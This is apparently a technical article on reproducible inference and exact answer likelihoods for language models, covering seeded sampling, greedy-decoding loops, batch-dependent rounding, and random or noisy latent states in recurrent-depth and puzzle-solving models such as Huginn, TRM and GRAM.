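A trace can also look like an ordinary random sample and still be reproducible. Computers usually generate "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value, called the seed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a sampler that does this in SGLang, a program for running language models. The sampler computes a noise value for each token from the seed, adds it to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Because the noise follows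 a Gumbel distribution, across many seeds the sampler picks each token exactly as often as ordinary sampling would.

With seed $s$, the trace is a fixed function $z_s(x)$ of the prompt, and

$$p_s(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, z_s(x)).$$

In the example, about 70% of seeds give trace A and a likelihood of 0.9 for "12", while the other 30% give trace B and a likelihood of 0.2. Each seed defines its own model, and averaging the likelihood over all seeds gives 0.69, the same as the freely sampling model. Computing that average exactly is equivalent to computing the original sum over traces.

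The seed should control only the trace. If it also determined the answer tokens, every answer would have a probability of 0 or 1. The seed also has to be public and fixed, because if a provider drew a secret new seed for each request, users would in effect be getting ordinary random sampling. Even with a fixed seed, a developer could game a particular test by trying many seeds and publishing the one that scores best.

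A provider could also publish 16 seeds and pick one at random for each request. The answer likelihood would then be the average of 16 known terms, and computing it would take 16 traces. If 11 of the seeds gave trace A, the likelihood of "12" would be $(11 \times 0.9 + 5 \times 0.2)/16 = 0.681$. This is close to 0.69, but an answer that free sampling reaches only through very rare traces would probably be missing from all 16.

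### What greedy traces cost

The clearest drawback of greedy decoding is repetition. A trace that repeats itself until it reaches the length limit gives no answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested open reasoning models on AIME, a high-school maths competition. They counted a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models looped in 76% of responses and the 32-billion version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, but QwQ-32B, the larger model whose output it learned from, looped in 4%. Looping was more common on harder problems. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of responses to the hardest problems and 13% of responses to the easiest.

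Pipis and colleagues trace much of the looping to steps that are hard to learn. Suppose the training text makes progress 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time, but the model can't distinguish the right next step from four wrong ones. It spreads the 70% evenly over the five steps, giving each 14%, so restating the fact becomes the most likely option. Greedy decoding then selects it every time. As the text repeats, the model also assigns a higher probability to further repetition.

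A seeded trace mostly avoids looping because the model can sample it at a normal temperature. Averaged over seeds, its accuracy is the same as with free sampling. Looping therefore results from always choosing the top token, which isn't necessary to make a trace deterministic.

Greedy decoding may also harm the strongest current models less, since Pipis and colleagues tested models with at most 32 billion parameters and found less looping in more capable ones. However, they suspect that hard enough problems would make any model loop. They also regard a higher temperature as a stopgap, because it reduces looping without correcting what the model failed to learn, and the weaker models still write much longer traces than their teachers. Greedy decoding can work well for short reasoning. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B answered 89% of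 a set of school maths problems correctly with greedy written reasoning.

### Arguments for and against determinism

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that deterministic inference is the wrong default for language models because it reduces reasoning to a single brittle path and hides how uncertain the model is. In their experiments, methods that combine several reasoning paths, such as self-consistency, did much worse on a deterministic system. This is a good argument against using one greedy trace for everything, but a deterministic system can also use several different traces. For example, a developer could run the model with 16 published seeds and return the most common answer.

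Joshi and colleagues argue that dangerous outputs can be rare, so a test with one deterministic run per prompt will underestimate the risk. That's right if the deployed model samples freely. But if it uses the same fixed trace as the test and samples only its answer, an evaluator can compute the probability of a rare harmful answer without waiting for it to appear. Joshi and colleagues also point out that determinism makes an exploit work reliably once someone has found it. Exact likelihoods don't help with this, and they might make exploits easier to find for an attacker who has the weights and the seed.

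The main arguments for removing the randomness are easier debugging and more reliable training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own outputs. If the software that generates the outputs computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains on them, the model is in effect learning from the outputs of a slightly different model. By September 2025, LMSYS and the developers of slime, a training framework, had made both generation and training repeatable, and two training runs of Qwen3-8B gave identical curves. LMSYS still listed removing the mismatch between generation and training as a goal.

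For a model that samples freely, Joshi and colleagues would accept *distributional reproducibility*, meaning that outputs can differ from run to run as long as their frequencies stay the same. But the one-term formula holds for a greedy or seeded trace only if every token is the same in every run.

### Why the same prompt can give different traces

On real hardware, even greedy decoding doesn't guarantee the same output every time. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. In bfloat16, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1, because each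 sum rounds back down.

Servers process requests from several users together in a batch, and the order in which the GPU adds numbers depends partly on the size of the batch. A user's result can therefore depend on how busy the service is. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identifies this as the main reason that identical requests to language models get different results. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026), the top tokens never changed when runs were repeated without changing the batch.

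Rounding changes a greedy trace only where the top two tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran text through Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, both alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 4.3% of positions where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. When they compared number formats, the top token changed at 320 positions in bfloat16, at 45 in the more precise float16 and at none in 32-bit arithmetic.

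Even at these low rates per token, many traces can change. If each token had an independent 0.3% chance of changing, only about 5% of 1,000-token traces would stay the same. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests on school maths problems, 53.8% of the generated texts differed in at least one place between batch sizes of 1 and 32.

Changing one early token can change the rest of a response. Yuan and colleagues ran models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In one case, two runs diverged at a token where "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in the first run, while "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in the second. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in bfloat16, the standard deviation of accuracy on AIME 2024 was 9.15 percentage points, or nearly three of the 30 problems. The length of its response to a given problem typically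 varied by about 9,000 tokens. For two models that don't write long reasoning traces, the standard deviation of accuracy was below two points.

If a change like this switches the trace in the arithmetic example from A to B, the likelihood of "12" falls from 0.9 to 0.2. The deployed model's likelihood is then an average over batch conditions, weighted by how often each condition occurs, which an outside user cannot know.

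Mixture-of-experts models have another source of variation. Their layers contain many subnetworks, called experts, and send each token only to the few with the highest scores. When two experts' scores are nearly tied, a rounding difference can swap one for the other. Jones notes that the model's output can jump when the routing changes, so the effect may be much larger than the rounding error that caused it. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested models with this kind of routing, so their results don't show how often such swaps happen.

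### What the remedies fix

The most direct remedy is *batch-invariant kernels*, GPU programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS built on Thinking Machines Lab's kernels and tested Qwen3-8B with 50 trials per setting. The normal software produced 18 different outputs in the worst case. The deterministic version produced only one in each setting, but was 34% slower on average. The September 2025 release didn't yet support mixture-of-experts models, and splitting a model across more than two GPUs required further changes. Batch-invariant kernels also don't remove differences between types of GPU.

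Seeded traces need these kernels too, because rounding can change which token scores highest after the noise is added. Setting a seed in standard software isn't enough. LMSYS had to replace PyTorch's usual sampling function because its results vary with batching.

Another option is 32-bit arithmetic, which takes roughly twice the memory and computation. Yuan and colleagues save memory by storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits for each calculation. This makes changes much rarer but doesn't rule them out. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the variation in accuracy fell to zero on AIME 2024, but a small amount remained on MATH500, a larger set of maths problems.

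Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead fine-tune the model to widen the gap between its top two tokens. This reduced the share of differing texts from 53.8% to 38.1% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The remaining changes happened at gaps as large as before, so the method makes changes rarer but can't guarantee a fixed trace.

A model can also pass a test for determinism at one sequence length and still be affected by batch size at another. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's experiments, batch size had no effect on sequences of 512 tokens, but at 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the top two scores at about 54% of positions.

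### Whether hidden reasoning is more stable

Rounding also affects hidden reasoning, but differently. Choosing a token discards any difference too small to change the choice, so a readable trace stays the same until a token changes, and then the rest of the trace can change completely. A continuous thought passes even a tiny difference on to the next step, so the answer likelihood should shift slightly at first. Later steps may then shrink or amplify the difference.

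Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, give a formula for this. Suppose each step multiplies existing differences by $L$ and adds independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions. After $M$ steps, the expected squared error is

$$\frac{1 - L^{2M}}{1 - L^2}\, d\sigma^2.$$

With six thoughts, the error is 1.33 times the noise from a single step when $L = 0.5$, and 1,365 times that noise when $L = 2$.

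Zou and colleagues also added random noise to GPT-2 models. The accuracy of written reasoning held steady up to a threshold and then dropped sharply, while a Coconut-trained model got steadily worse from the smallest amounts of noise. *Latent Reasoning via Sentence Embedding Prediction* (2025) reports a similar result for a model that reasons in vectors that each represent a sentence. The model withstood noise better when it turned each vector into words and back. But both studies added artificial noise and did not measure rounding differences. Zou and colleagues' proof that written reasoning is robust also assumes that noise never changes the top token, so it doesn't cover near-ties, where rounding on real hardware can change it.

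In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) studied rounding within a single run of Llama-3.1-8B by making extremely small changes to its input vectors. Most changes had no effect on the final hidden state because rounding removed them, but a few made it jump by an amount that was small in absolute terms and much larger than the change itself. The probabilities of single tokens aren't perfectly stable either. Fu (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, finds significant variation mainly for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) finds that the values commercial services return for the same prompt fluctuate around an average. An "exact" likelihood is therefore exact only up to rounding, even for a model that answers directly.

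The closest measurement for reasoning over many steps comes from Jones, who studied Soft Thinking, a method in which the model's next input is an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by each token's probability. Reducing the batch size from 16 to 8, with nothing else altered, changed 21% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to 256 school maths problems, compared with 2.3% for ordinary greedy reasoning.

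This comparison is only weak evidence against continuous reasoning. The model answered at most 30% of the problems correctly with Soft Thinking. In the same setup, a different batch size still changed 17.6% of the answers when the model fed back only the top token, so averaging the embeddings explains little of the difference. Jones also tested three models trained for reasoning, and nearly all of their changed answers came from problems where the model ran out of its token budget. When the models finished within budget, the batch size changed 3 of 480 answers with Soft Thinking and none of 477 with sampled text.

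Jones also ran a simplified version of the feedback loop in high-precision arithmetic. When the loop was chaotic, rounding differences grew until the two runs had clearly separated in 190 of 192 cases. The runs stayed close together in 182 of the 192 cases where the loop settled into repeating text. Some looped models may also be protected from rounding differences. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that some, but not all, of them settle at a fixed point as the rounds continue, and a loop that settles should shrink small differences, at least near that point.

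Nobody appears to have published measurements of how batch size affects the answer likelihoods of Coconut-style or recurrent-depth models. The experiment would need few resources. One could run the same prompts alone and in batches, score the same candidate answers each time, and compare the probabilities.

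## Random starting states in recurrent-depth models

Huginn, the recurrent-depth model by Geiping and colleagues, can answer without writing out any reasoning, but its loop starts from a random vector. The probability of an answer is therefore an average over all possible starting vectors. If the loop reaches the same final state from every start, a single run gives this probability. Otherwise, different starts can give different answers, and some puzzle-solving models benefit from this variation.

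### How the loop starts

Huginn has only eight layers, in three groups. The first two layers, called the prelude $P$, turn the text into a vector for each token. The next four form the core block $R$, which the model repeats. The last two, the coda $C$, turn the final state into next-token probabilities. For $r$ rounds, the computation is

$$e = P(x), \qquad s_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad p = C(s_r).$$

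Here $s_i$ is the latent state after round $i$. It has 5,280 coordinates for each token, so a 100-token prompt starts from 528,000 random numbers. At the start of each round, a learned matrix combines the current state with $e$, so every round has direct access to the text. With 32 rounds, each token passes through $2 + 4 \times 32 + 2 = 132$ layers.

Geiping and colleagues randomize $s_0$ because earlier work suggested that this makes the loop more stable and helps it reach an end state that doesn't depend on the start. They compare the loop to gradient descent, which can start from any point and reach a function's minimum by repeating the same update, using the data at every step. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) copies the design for a similar reason, arguing that a random start, together with the repeated input, pushes the block towards a result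 that depends on the input and away from memorizing how many rounds it has run.

A model can also become insensitive to its starting state by learning to ignore the incoming state, which makes extra rounds useless. This happened in one of Geiping and colleagues' failed training runs, where predictions were no better after 32 rounds than after one. The final model does benefit from extra rounds, solving 34.8% of a set of school maths problems with 32 rounds and none with one.

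### The average over starting states

Let $s_0$ stand for the starting vectors of all tokens in the prompt and the answer. Once these are known, nothing else before the output is random, so the answer likelihood is

$$p(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\!\left[\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, s_0)\right].$$

Averaging each token's probability separately and multiplying the results generally gives the wrong probability for the whole answer, because the tokens share noise. The computation for each new token uses the cached vectors of earlier tokens, normally those from the same round, as Huang, Shi and colleagues describe in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026). Those vectors come from states that began as noise, so one draw of the prompt's noise can affect every token of the answer.

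Suppose the prompt's noise has two equally likely outcomes. In the first, both tokens of a two-token answer have a probability of 0.9, and in the second, both have a probability of 0.1. The answer likelihood is

$$\frac{0.9^2 + 0.1^2}{2} = 0.41.$$

Averaging each token's probability separately gives 0.5 for both, and a product of 0.25. The chain rule of probability still holds, but the second token's probability given the first is $0.41/0.5 = 0.82$, not 0.5, because a run that has produced the first token probably had the favourable noise.

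The figure of 0.25 would be correct if the software reprocessed the whole text with new noise before every token, because no noise would carry over from one token to the next. Storing vectors for earlier tokens normally only saves time, but in a model with random starts it can change the answer likelihood.

One can estimate the average by drawing several random starting states, multiplying the answer's token probabilities for each, and averaging the products. The estimate has Monte Carlo error, but it doesn't require sampling the answer itself, because every start gives even a rare answer a nonzero likelihood. The number of starts needed depends on how much the likelihood varies between them.

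### Evidence for path independence

A loop is *path independent* if it ends in the same behaviour whatever its starting state. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) studied this property in equilibrium models, which are networks designed to repeat a computation until it settles. The more path independent a model was, the better it did on problems harder than its training examples. Results on these harder problems improved with changes that promoted path independence and worsened with changes that penalized it. In models that did well on familiar problems, path independence on an unfamiliar example correlated strongly with a correct answer.

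Geiping and colleagues use plots to support their report that Huginn is path independent. They restarted the loop from up to five random states on a maths question, a trivia question and an unsafe request. They then plotted the paths of the latent states in the directions in which the states vary most, six in one figure and 40 in the more detailed ones. Paths from different starts quickly come together in these directions. This is good evidence that the loop behaves similarly from different starts, but the plots leave out most of the 5,280 dimensions and don't show whether the next-token probabilities agree.

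In *FlyingStart*, Li, Lu and Ni (2026) measured how quickly Huginn's states settle. They generated 64 tokens after each of eight maths prompts and tracked how far the state at each round was from the state after 32 rounds. Each round multiplied this distance by about 0.745, and the end state did not depend on the random start. At that rate, 32 rounds shrink a difference to less than one ten-thousandth of its original size.

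Li and colleagues found similar behaviour in looped models that other researchers had made from ordinary pretrained models. In a version of TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters, the end states from different starting states differed by less than 0.01%. A looped version of Llama settled much faster than Huginn, and its relative distance to the end state was 0.004 after eight rounds.

Huginn settles more slowly while it reads a prompt. On maths text, the relative distance between its states and their 32-round values was still 0.24 after 16 rounds and 0.12 after 24, so each round shrank the distance by only about 9%. This is probably because all the tokens of a prompt start from noise together, so each one reads vectors from neighbours that haven't settled either. During generation, Li and colleagues kept only the last round's vectors for each earlier token, so a new token could read settled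 states from the start. In a separate test on maths problems, this reduced the average number of rounds a token needed from 17.9 to 11.1.

Huang and colleagues prove a related result for the limit of many rounds. Suppose the earlier tokens' vectors converge, and each round shrinks differences in the new token's state by at least a fixed factor, whichever of those vectors it uses. The new token's state then converges to the same value from any start, and so do the next-token probabilities, whether the model uses the earlier tokens' changing vectors or only their final ones. But a real model stops after finitely many rounds, when some tokens may not have settled. Huang and colleagues found that Huginn's tokens converge at different depths, and that later tokens sometimes settle before earlier ones.

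Accuracy also varies little between random seeds. Li and colleagues tested Huginn on 5,078 maths problems with greedy decoding. Over three seeds, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.36 percentage points with 10 rounds and 0.22 with 12. However, average accuracy can stay stable while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and it gives little information about the probability of a rare answer.

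### How much the answer likelihood can vary

If every round shrinks differences by a known factor, there is a limit to how much the start can affect the answer likelihood. Take two runs on the same text whose initial states, over all tokens together, are a distance $D$ apart. Suppose each round multiplies the distance by at most $c$, where $c < 1$, and that no token's score before the softmax changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance. The bound then takes three steps:

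1. After $r$ rounds, the states are at most $D c^r$ apart.
2. Each token's score therefore differs by at most $\delta = L D c^r$ between the runs.
3. The log-probability of token $v$ is $\ell_v - \log \sum_u e^{\ell_u}$, where $\ell_u$ is the score of token $u$. The first term differs by at most $\delta$. The sum changes by a factor of at most $e^{\delta}$, so its logarithm also differs by at most $\delta$.

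Adding the two differences gives

$$|\log p(v) - \log p'(v)| \le 2 L D c^r.$$

For an answer of $n$ tokens, the log-likelihoods differ by at most $2 n L D c^r$. The table uses an invented value of $L \cdot D = 10$. The rates are Li and colleagues' averages, 0.745 for generation and 0.91 for reading a prompt.

| Shrinkage per round $c$ | Rounds $r$ | Largest difference per token | Over 100 tokens | Largest ratio between likelihoods |
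|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.745 | 32 | 0.0016 | 0.16 | 1.18 |
| 0.8 | 32 | 0.016 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.8 | 64 | 0.000013 | 0.0013 | 1.001 |
| 0.91 | 32 | 0.98 | 98 | more than $10^{42}$ |
| 0.91 | 64 | 0.048 | 4.8 | about 120 |

With $c = 0.8$ and 32 rounds, a difference of 0.016 per token could change the answer likelihood by a factor of nearly five over 100 tokens. Doubling the rounds to 64 reduces the possible change to about 0.1%.

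The average over starts lies between the smallest and largest likelihoods from any single start. One run therefore gives the answer likelihood to within the factor in the last column, if $D$ is the largest possible distance between two starts. Huginn has such a maximum because Geiping and colleagues cut off the tails of the Gaussian.

The bound assumes the worst case, where every token's error is as large as possible and in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the total over 100 tokens would be closer to 10 times the error per token than to 100 times. But tokens that share the prompt's noise may well have correlated errors, so it isn't safe to assume they cancel.

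The measured rates also don't guarantee that the bound holds for Huginn, because some tokens could converge much more slowly than the average of 0.745. The difference between 0.745 and 0.91 matters for scoring too. If a scorer processes a whole candidate answer in parallel, the answer's tokens start from noise together, as prompt tokens do, and may depend more on their starting states than they would during generation.

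Running 64 rounds takes each token through 260 layers, about twice as many as 32 rounds. This doesn't seem to harm Huginn's output, which scored 5.69 with 64 rounds and 5.66 with 32 on a conversation test by Geiping and colleagues. But a likelihood computed with 64 rounds is correct only for a model that also generates with 64 rounds.

### Orbits and drifting states

The bound doesn't apply to every token, because some of Huginn's states don't seem to settle. In a maths question about someone who eats a 3-egg omelet every morning, Geiping and colleagues found that the state for the token "3" moves in an orbit. In an unsafe request, the state for "wrong" drifts steadily in one direction, and the model might use this drift to count rounds. These movements can't occur if every round shrinks all differences between states, because the states would then converge to a single point.

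An orbit can preserve information about the loop's starting state. If the state moves 30 degrees around a circle in every round, two runs that join the circle 90 degrees apart will stay 90 degrees apart, however many rounds they run. Both runs end in the same orbit, so the loop is path independent in Anil and colleagues' sense. Their definition requires the same long-run behaviour but not the same state at a given round. The coda reads the state at one round, so the two runs can give different next-token probabilities. The same can happen with a drifting state if one run stays a fixed distance ahead of another.

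Runs from different starts may still reach the same point of an orbit in the same round, for example if the first few rounds remove most of the differences before the orbit begins. The position on the orbit may also have little effect on the output. Geiping and colleagues' plots show that the paths overlap, but it is hard to tell from them whether two runs are at the same point in the same round. A direct test would score the same answer from many starts and compare the likelihoods.

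The orbits are compatible with Li and colleagues' measurements, which average the shrinkage rate over hundreds of generated tokens and so could miss a few whose states orbit. The token "3" is also part of a prompt, and Huginn's states settle more slowly on prompt tokens than on generated ones.

### Puzzle models that benefit from different starts

On hard puzzles, a model that reaches different answers from different starting states can try several states and keep the best answer. Kubo, Kamiya and colleagues (2026) do this in *C-Voting* with confidence-based voting. They run the model from many random initial states and get a complete solution from each. For each solution, they average the probability of the most likely value over all the cells the model has to fill, and they return the solution with the highest average.

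They first tested the method on AKOrN, a recurrent model that already had a voting method that scores each final state with an energy function. With 4,096 random starts, confidence-based voting solved 94.4% of a set of hard Sudokus, compared with 89.5% for energy-based voting. They also built ItrSA++, a model with about 3 million parameters that always starts from random noise. With voting, it solved 95.2% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a harder set, and 78.6% of a set of mazes. HRM's published results are 55.0% and 74.5%.

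Kubo and colleagues also compared the model's confidence across 32 starts on the same puzzle. On Sudokus that the model got wrong, confidence varied widely. On mazes, it varied little even when the answer was wrong, and voting helped less. The Sudoku result fits Anil and colleagues' finding that path independence correlates with correct answers, but the maze result shows that a model can be consistently wrong.

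Voting helped HRM less, which normally uses the same initial vectors every time. Kubo and colleagues retrained it with random ones. Its accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme then rose with the number of starts, but the gains were limited. The researchers suggest that randomness can destabilize a model designed for a fixed start.

Illouz (2026), in *Resample the Answer*, adds random restarts to TRM without retraining it. TRM's answer state and its other latent state, which Illouz calls the reasoning state, both start from fixed vectors, so if the model fails on a puzzle, running it again gives exactly the same failure. Illouz uses TRM's halting score, which predicts whether the current answer is correct, to decide when to try again:

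1. The model makes its normal run of 16 steps. If the halting score is zero or higher, it returns the answer.
2. Otherwise, it starts again with random vectors in the answer state for every cell it has to fill. The reasoning state gets its usual starting vectors.
3. It stops at the first answer with a halting score of zero or higher. If no answer passes after 64 restarts, it returns the one with the highest score.

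This raised accuracy from 85.9% to 99.4% on 1,000 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, and from 68.8% to 85.6% on 308 pencil puzzles of five types. Because most puzzles needed no restart, a Sudoku took the equivalent of only 2.03 normal runs on average, and a pencil puzzle 7.08.

With up to 64 restarts, Illouz recovered 96% of the failed Sudokus and 54% of the failed pencil puzzles by randomizing the answer state, compared with 85% and 27% by randomizing the reasoning state. TRM recomputes its reasoning state from the puzzle and the answer state at every update, and Illouz suggests that this removes much of the noise in the reasoning state. One part of a loop's starting state can therefore still determine the result after the updates have largely erased another part.

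For models like these, a single random start can give a very misleading answer likelihood. Suppose 20% of starts lead to a particular grid with near certainty and the rest almost never do. The grid's answer likelihood is then about 0.2, but each run gives a value close to 1 or 0. Computing the likelihood from one sampled trace has the same problem.

Voting and restarts can still have exact likelihoods if the developer uses a published list of starting states, like the published seeds for written traces. Computing an exact likelihood would take as many runs as the procedure itself, which is 4,096 in the largest AKOrN experiment.

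### Fixing the initial state

To make a recurrent-depth model deterministic, a developer can use the same initial state on every run. The average then has one term:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, s_0^{*}),$$

where $s_0^{*}$ is the fixed start. This likelihood is exact even if the loop orbits, drifts or stops long before it has settled. Path independence affects only how close it is to the likelihood under random starts. If the loop isn't path independent, fixing the start may make some answers much more or less likely, and an answer that the model reaches only from other starts may almost disappear.

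For a model that is already trained, the safest choice is probably to draw a starting state at random once, then save and reuse it, since the model has learned to work from random starting states. The saved state needs a vector for each position in the text. Saving only a seed can fail if the software draws vectors one at a time during generation but all at once during scoring, because the same position may then get different vectors. Computing each vector from the seed and the position avoids this.

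A vector of zeros is a simpler starting state than random noise, but it is unlike the states Huginn started from in training. Li and colleagues found that zeros are closer to the end state on average (a relative distance of 1.00, compared with 1.17 for noise), yet Huginn took 0.26 more rounds per token to converge from zeros. Accuracy stayed about the same. Starting every token from the average end state also slowed convergence, by about 0.3 rounds.

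Li and colleagues' FlyingStart begins the loop for each token from a prediction of that token's end state. A linear map makes the prediction from the prelude's output and the previous token's final state. On Huginn, this saves about 1.7 rounds per token. FlyingStart uses 14–19% fewer layers than the strongest earlier training-free method at the same accuracy. The map is deterministic, but in the main experiments it applies only to generated tokens, and the prompt still starts from noise. For an exact likelihood, the prompt would need a fixed start too.

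Developers can also drop the random start from training. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained two models with 730 million parameters on 336 billion tokens. The models were identical except that one started its loop from random noise and the other from the prelude's output $e$. Both received $e$ in every round, so Geiping and colleagues' objection to supplying the input only at the start doesn't apply.

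Neither start was consistently better. The model with the random start scored 3.3 points higher on a science test and 1.2 points higher on school maths. It scored 1.3 to 2.1 points lower on four tests of general knowledge, competition maths and two kinds of programming problem. On the other four tests, the difference was less than a point. With only one reported run per design, differences this small could partly reflect chance.

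The comparison didn't measure the main reasons for using a random start, which are path independence and continued improvement when the models run for more rounds than in training. Results from smaller puzzle models give some evidence for random starts. Illouz cites single training runs of TRM in which accuracy was 84.1% with fixed starts and at best 87.3% with random values in both states. A developer could train with random starts and fix the start only at deployment, which makes the likelihood exact and keeps any benefit of the randomness in training.

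## Randomness added during hidden reasoning

A random starting state puts all of a model's noise at the beginning of its loop. Many newer systems draw fresh noise at every step of the hidden reasoning, mostly because this makes them more accurate. The probability of an answer is still easy to compute for any one run, but the overall probability is again an average over all the hidden reasoning paths the model could have taken.

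### Why designers add noise

A deterministic loop can get stuck. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2026) tracked TRM's latent states while it solved pencil puzzles. On some puzzles, the state reached a good region within a few steps and stayed there. On others, it hovered in a bad region before jumping to a good one. On the puzzles TRM failed, the state never left the bad region. Running the loop 100 times longer raised accuracy only from 81.2% to 83.4%.

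A single fixed output is also a drawback on open-ended tasks. In *Generative Recursive Reasoning*, Baek, Jo and colleagues (2026) trained TRM to draw handwritten digits from an empty input, and it produced nearly the same image on every run.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a question, and training makes the best-rewarded attempts more likely. If the thoughts are a fixed function of the question, all the attempts share them, so the rewards can't show whether other thoughts would have worked better. *DLaR* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this lack of exploration a critical limitation of latent reasoning. A developer could still reward sampled answers and pass gradients back through the thoughts, but this would only compare different answers produced from the same thoughts.

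Soft Thinking, which feeds back a weighted average of token embeddings, has a similar problem. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Single-Threaded Reasoners*, found that the most likely token dominates the average, so the model behaves much as it does under greedy decoding. They fix this by adding Gumbel noise to each token's log-probability before computing the weights, with a temperature that controls how far the weights concentrate on one token. The table shows average scores on eight maths, science and coding benchmarks.

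| Model | Sampled text | Soft Thinking | Soft Thinking with Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.50 | 71.50 | 79.55 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.35 | 80.06 | 83.63 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 82.99 | 79.21 | 84.62 |

The noise clearly helps Soft Thinking, but Soft Thinking with noise leads sampled text by only 1 to 2 points. Some of that lead may come from tuning, since Wu and colleagues tried seven temperatures for the noise and only one for the text.

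### GRAM: a learned perturbation at every update

Baek and colleagues' model, GRAM, has about 10 million parameters and the same kind of loop as HRM and TRM, with a low-level and a high-level state. One transition has three steps:

1. The model updates the low-level state several times (six for Sudoku) while the high-level state stays fixed.
2. It computes a proposed new high-level state, $u$.
3. A small network reads $u$ and outputs a mean and a variance. The model draws a perturbation $\epsilon$ from the Gaussian with that mean and variance, and the new high-level state is $u + \epsilon$.

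The mean can steer the reasoning in a useful direction, and the variance sets how widely the model explores. GRAM normally makes 48 transitions on a Sudoku. Each transition uses 512 random numbers for each of 97 positions (81 cells plus 16 extra positions), so a single run uses about 2.4 million.

The answer likelihood is an integral over every path that the latent states could take, which makes direct training on it intractable, as Baek and colleagues explain. They use a variational lower bound instead. During training, a second noise network, $q$, sees the correct answer and proposes perturbations that lead to it. The bound rewards final states that predict the answer and penalizes $q$ for straying from the noise that the model would draw by itself:

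$$\log p(y \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(y \mid z_{\text{final}}, x)] - \sum_t \mathbb{E}_q[\mathrm{KL}_t].$$

Here $z_{\text{final}}$ is the last latent state, and $\mathrm{KL}_t$ measures how much the two noise distributions differ at transition $t$. Suppose the final states predict the answer perfectly, so the first term is 0, and the penalties add up to 6. The bound then shows only that the answer's probability is between $e^{-6} \approx 0.0025$ and 1.

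To save memory, the actual training loss includes the penalty for only the last of every three transitions, so it isn't a bound. Leaving out penalties raises the value, so a likelihood calculated from the loss could be too high. Baek and colleagues checked that the full bound also improved throughout training, which supports the shortcut as a training method.

The bound also assumes a model that samples its output, whereas GRAM returns the most likely value for each cell. GRAM's final state therefore determines its answer, and the likelihood of an answer $y$ is the probability that the noise leads to a state that decodes to $y$. Each run either produces $y$ or does not. Averaging the probabilities that the final states give to $y$ would instead estimate the likelihood under a model that samples its output.

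GRAM did better than related deterministic models on every task below. In N-Queens, a model has to place the remaining queens on a board so that no two attack each other, and many boards have several solutions.

| Measure | Best deterministic model | GRAM, one run | GRAM, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme, puzzles solved | 83.6% | 86.6% | 96.1% |
| 8×8 N-Queens, valid boards | 78.7% | 99.5% | 100% |
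| 10×10 N-Queens, valid boards | 50.0% | 89.7% | 100% |
| 8×8 N-Queens, share of solutions found | 26.7% | – | 89.7% |
| 10×10 N-Queens, share of solutions found | 6.2% | – | 57.5% |

A majority vote across the 20 Sudoku runs picks the final answer. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain, because TRM solved 92.1% of the puzzles when it ran for longer with nearly the same compute.

On N-Queens, Baek and colleagues found that an ordinary model that writes the board one token at a time did about as well as GRAM, which weakens the case for hidden noise. The ordinary model produced valid 10×10 boards 90.0% of the time with one sample and found 53.2% of the solutions with 20 samples. All its randomness is in the choice of output tokens, so its answer likelihoods can be computed exactly.

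The training data also seem to matter a lot. In Baek and colleagues' test, where the same board could appear in training with different solutions, TRM got only 17.5% of the 10×10 boards right. Sghaier and colleagues trained TRM only on boards with a single solution, and it completed 82.4% of 10×10 test boards, most of which had several solutions. The two test sets may differ in difficulty, but the gap suggests that conflicting training examples caused much of TRM's failure in the first test.

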